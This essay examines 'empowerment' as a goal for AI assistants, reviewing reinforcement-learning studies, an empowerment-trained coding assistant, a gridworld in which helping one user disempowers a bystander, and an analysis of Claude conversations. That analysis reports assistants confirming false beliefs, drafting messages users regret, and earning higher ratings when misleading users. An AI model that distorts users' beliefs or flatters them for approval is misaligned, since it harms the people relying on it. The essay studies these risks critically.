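A person's options may be easier to count than her influence. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2022), Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques trained software agents to increase the number of states that another agent could reach, a measure that doesn't require watching the other agent's actions. In three simulated environments, their agents did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. This is encouraging, but the agents they helped were also simulated, and had the kind of goals that are usually easier to achieve when an agent can reach more places easily.

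In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) have the assistant maximise *effective empowerment*, which measures how much a person's actual choices influence what happens later. Unlike ordinary empowerment, which depends on everything she could do, it depends on what she tends to do. A board of useless switches therefore adds nothing to it if she never touches them.

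The change to effective empowerment works against people with settled habits. Suppose a woman can go to chapel or to the market each morning, and the choice completely determines how her day goes. Her ordinary empowerment is 1 bit, whichever she prefers. Her effective empowerment is 1 bit if she goes to each half the time, 0.47 bits if she goes to chapel nine days in ten, and zero if she always goes to chapel. In that last case she scores the same as a prisoner with no choice, even though the market is still open to her. An assistant that maximised this measure would have reason to steer her towards situations in which her choices are less predictable.

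Myers and colleagues prove that effective empowerment can still be a reasonable stand-in for what people want. Over a long enough horizon, a high score guarantees a minimum average reward. But the proof assumes that a person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world. The guarantee therefore applies only to the average over those goals, so it doesn't cover the woman who wants only the chapel.

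On a grid with two blocks, their assistant eventually did about as well as the earlier method of Du and colleagues. With more blocks it did much better, while the earlier method did worse than moving blocks at random. They also tested their assistant in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. Software trained to imitate people played the human cook. In a cramped kitchen their assistant scored 91, against 39 for an assistant that inferred the cook's goals and 69 for one that acted at random. Since the goal-inferring assistant did worse than random behaviour, the result is probably better evidence of how badly inference can go than of how good empowerment is.

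In one example, a simulated cook puts an onion in an empty pot, and the assistant adds another to the same pot, although a second pot is nearly full. The assistant follows the cook's lead because that gives her action more effect. Somebody who likes to be in charge of the kitchen would appreciate this, but somebody who just wants soup might prefer help filling the second pot.

### An assistant that writes only what it can predict

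Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to a coding assistant for real programmers. To train it, they cut a finished program at a random point and use a language model to estimate how likely the real continuation was. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the model gives the next three words probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9, which multiply to about 0.81. If the fourth word has a probability of 0.3, the product falls to about 0.24, so they train the assistant to write the first three words and then stop.

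Predictable text reveals little about where a program is going, so a programmer has little influence on the result while she types it. An assistant that types it for her empowers her by letting her reach the next real decision sooner. But unpredictable text doesn't always give her much influence either. Her choice of a variable name, for example, may be impossible to guess and still make no difference.

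In the main test, 18 people each attempted one of two programming problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. The comparison assistant was the same language model without the special training, limited to short suggestions.

| | Trained to empower | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78 per cent | 22 per cent |
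| Participants who found it more relevant | 61 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1 per cent | 6.2 per cent |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance. Participants' preference for the empowering assistant probably wasn't, but the reason for it is unclear. That assistant made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long. Participants rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from each assistant, so they may simply have preferred the one that interrupted them less. Testing a third assistant that made equally few and equally short suggestions, but at arbitrary points, would have helped to show whether this was the reason.

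Ellis and colleagues also used a language model to simulate the programmer on 554 competition problems. The simulated programmer solved 17.6 per cent of the problems with one of the small assistants they trained, and 7.0 per cent with the best rival assistant. Some of the rivals also kept their suggestions short, so brevity is less likely to be the full explanation.

### Which work people want to keep

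The simulated programmer had instructions to accept any suggestion that helped and introduced no bugs, and never to reject one for being minor. The instructions therefore gave it no preference for writing anything itself. One of the scores in the experiment also penalises work, counting each word the programmer writes as five times as much effort as each word it reads.

In the conference version of the research, Ellis and colleagues state their assumption that people like an assistant that completes the "easy tasks" and leaves them the interesting work. The software finds the easy tasks by looking for text that is easy to predict, so this approach works only if people are glad to give up predictable work.

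This is often true for programmers in a hurry. It suits the graduate even better, because she changes careers once the work becomes routine. But the novice will say the same psalms for the rest of her life, and hardly any text is easier to predict. An assistant that finished them for her would defeat her purpose in saying them. The farmer might also want to walk his fields himself every morning, and a student learning to program needs to write the dull parts too.

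The method also gives more help to people who resemble the examples it has learned from. A programmer with an unusual style is harder to predict, so the assistant completes less of her work. She may prefer that, but if typing is a burden, she has to do more of it than her conventional colleagues do. A language model wrote the training examples, which were solutions to contest problems, so they may not reflect how people program. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only competitive programming, though they expect the approach to work for other writing.

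A designer could fix some of this by letting people mark the work they want to keep. That would be sensible, but the assistant would then rely on what its user had told it about her values.

### The person nobody asked the assistant to help

In all these experiments the assistant serves one person and treats everyone else as part of the environment. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. In their test, Disempower-Grid, a user and a bystander each try to reach their own squares on a five-by-five grid while an assistant moves boxes to help the user.

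They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. In each layout, they trained the assistant once to maximise the user's empowerment and once to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then measured the bystander's effective empowerment with the trained assistant and with one that acted at random. If the bystander had less with the trained assistant, they counted the layout as a case of disempowerment.

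| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses when it maximises empowerment | Bystander loses when it infers the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43 per cent | 49 per cent |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56 per cent | 61 per cent |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31 per cent | 58 per cent |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 per cent | 96 per cent |

Maximising empowerment harmed the bystander less than inferring the user's goal did, clearly so for the two most capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suggest that a goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes her to prevent it. The empowerment-maximising assistant assumes, when calculating the user's prospects, that the bystander will move at random, so it gains less by stopping her.

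The percentages show how often the bystander lost something, not how much she lost. They also depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In one layout the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant never moves the box because the user has no reason to go there. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have freed her by accident. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, she would not count as disempowered. Raz's example of Uruguay raised the same difficulty about whether failing to help counts as hindering.

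Even so, the main finding would be hard to avoid wherever people share scarce things. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to meet. Keeping options open can use up more of a scarce good than pursuing one plan does. If the graduate's assistant holds flats in three cities in case she wants to move, someone who hopes to spend his whole life in one of those cities may not find a flat there because she is holding one she doesn't use.

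One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. The researchers tried this in 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander gained in 52 per cent of them and saw no significant change in the rest, but the user reached fewer of her goals. The researchers weighted the two people equally and say there is no correct answer about whom to put first. The remedy is harder to apply with more bystanders, because the assistant has to know what each of them can do.

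### Cannell's case for empowerment as almost the only goal

In his essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), the writer Jacob Cannell gives empowerment a much larger role, proposing it as the main goal for an AI far more capable than people. He starts from the observation that very different long-term plans need the same things first. Someone who wants to build a cathedral and someone who wants to explore the galaxy will both do better if they are alive, healthy, well informed and rich. The further ahead people plan, the more their plans have in common at the start.

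An AI that increased humanity's power over the long term would therefore serve people's goals without needing a full description of them. That would be a great advantage, because nobody knows how to write one, and an AI that pursued a slightly wrong one might do enormous damage. Cannell says "almost" because people also want short-term things, such as comfort and pleasure, which the AI would still have to learn about.

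This is Rawls's argument for primary goods on a much larger scale, and it is most persuasive when the alternative is an AI that pursues an unrelated goal. A person who is dead or powerless can't pursue any conception of the good that requires her to act. Protecting people from death and powerlessness seems about as close to neutral as a machine's goal can be.

The fact that people with different plans gather the same resources is a less persuasive reason to keep maximising those resources, because people gather them to use them, and will use them differently. Someone who wants to build a cathedral eventually has to spend her money on it, which leaves her with less power to do anything else. An AI that valued only power would treat that spending as a loss. Deciding when she has gathered enough requires knowing what she wants the resources for.

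Myers and colleagues raise this objection against their own proposal. A family that decides to have a child has far fewer places to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to get in the way of families having children. A defender of empowerment could answer that children add to their parents' influence in the long run. That may be true of many children, but it makes the case for having a child depend on whether it gives the parents more power, and most parents don't see it that way. The answer also doesn't work for the novice, who is giving up her power on purpose.

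A better answer is for an AI to increase people's power but obey them when they choose to give some of it up. This would protect the novice as long as obedience took priority when the two conflicted. But the AI would then have a second goal that sometimes overrides the first, and this second goal would mostly determine how it treats people who want to commit themselves. It would also need a rule against arranging the novice's life so that she never asked to give up power.

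Myers and colleagues also warn that a designer can reverse the objective by changing its sign. The same software could then reduce the power of its owner's political opponents, so even an ideal measure of empowerment would not determine whose power a machine should increase.

### Losing one's own judgement

A person can have plenty of options and still be disempowered in another sense. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call someone *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. By this definition, a prisoner who sees his situation clearly and acts on his own values is more empowered within it than a millionaire whose assistant has misled him.

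Their example is a man deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could give him false information about what lives there, pressure him into caring less about the forest, or write a public comment for him that doesn't express what he thinks. In each case he has as many options as before.

The researchers, two of them at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they used software to read the conversations, with one model screening out irrelevant ones and another grading the rest. Since a transcript rarely shows what a person really values, the grades mostly measure the *potential* for disempowerment, such as when an assistant confirms a delusion or a user hands over every decision.

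Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and severe potential for distorted actions were each rarer, but both appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

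There were signs that users had already adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and had already acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted, and regretted it at once. The researchers report phrases such as "It wasn't me". This counts against the idea that people are glad to lose predictable work, since a personal message, such as an apology to one's wife, may be quite predictable. The true rates of harm are probably higher, because the method counts only people who mention the harm in the same conversation. The researchers found no actual cases of distorted value judgement, perhaps because people seldom notice them.

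Sharma and colleagues then looked at a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got better ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Those that showed regrettable actions got worse ratings. This suggests people who were misled often didn't know it. The ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and we can't tell how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. But a company that trained its assistant to please users in the moment would risk making it more likely to disempower them.

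The novice does much better under this notion of empowerment than under a count of options, as she does under self-determination theory, and Sharma and colleagues explicitly say that deferring to others need not be a problem. But the notion is not neutral either. They hold that each person must discover her values for herself, whereas the novice might say that she received hers from the Church. In their grading scheme, an assistant gets the best grade on value judgements when it offers several perspectives and imposes none. A believer who asks whether something is a sin may want one answer, and if she asks regularly, they would rate the potential for harm as moderate.

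A nun has good reason to be more suspicious of a chatbot than of her abbess, who knows her, shares her faith and has to live with the results. That is a reason to doubt the chatbot's authority, but it doesn't show that people should work out their values by themselves.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their assistants

Both companies publish the principles they want their assistants to follow, and neither tells them to maximise people's options. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes the assistant as "a tool designed to empower users and developers". OpenAI wants to maximise users' autonomy, meaning their ability to use and adapt the tool as they like, as far as is safe. The assistant must not steer people in pursuit of its own agenda. On disputed moral questions, it should normally set out the main views without adopting one, except on matters such as grave violations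 of human rights.

This comes closest to neutrality of aim, though OpenAI departs from it in places. In the same version, OpenAI asks the assistant to support users' ties with other people and to avoid encouraging emotional reliance on itself. Most people would welcome that, but a recluse who prefers talking to software could fairly say that OpenAI has taken a view about how he should live.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should respect people's choices, including ones it would not make, and help them on their own terms. If a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Claude should generally lean towards that person's autonomy. On political and moral controversies, it should behave rather like a judge or a civil servant, who serves people on every side. This resembles neutrality of treatment between the parties to a controversy.

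Anthropic wants Claude to care about its users' long-term flourishing, and to draw on what people have generally learned about being a good presence in somebody's life. This is a form of moderate perfectionism rather than neutrality about what is good for users, because it treats honesty and support for their growth as good for them, and flattery and encouraging isolation as bad.

Anthropic also considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but if she has said that she wants to improve, Claude should help her learn. This test is better than predictability at identifying which work people want to keep, because it depends on the person's own aims, though it somewhat favours people who are comfortable reflecting on their lives.

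Neither company claims that its assistant is neutral in its effects, and such a claim would be hard to believe given how many people use them. Suppose the novice asked either assistant to help her prepare for the convent and to stop suggesting other careers. The assistant could reasonably agree under its principles, because the choice is hers, but it would still have to tell her the truth if she asked whether she was free to leave.
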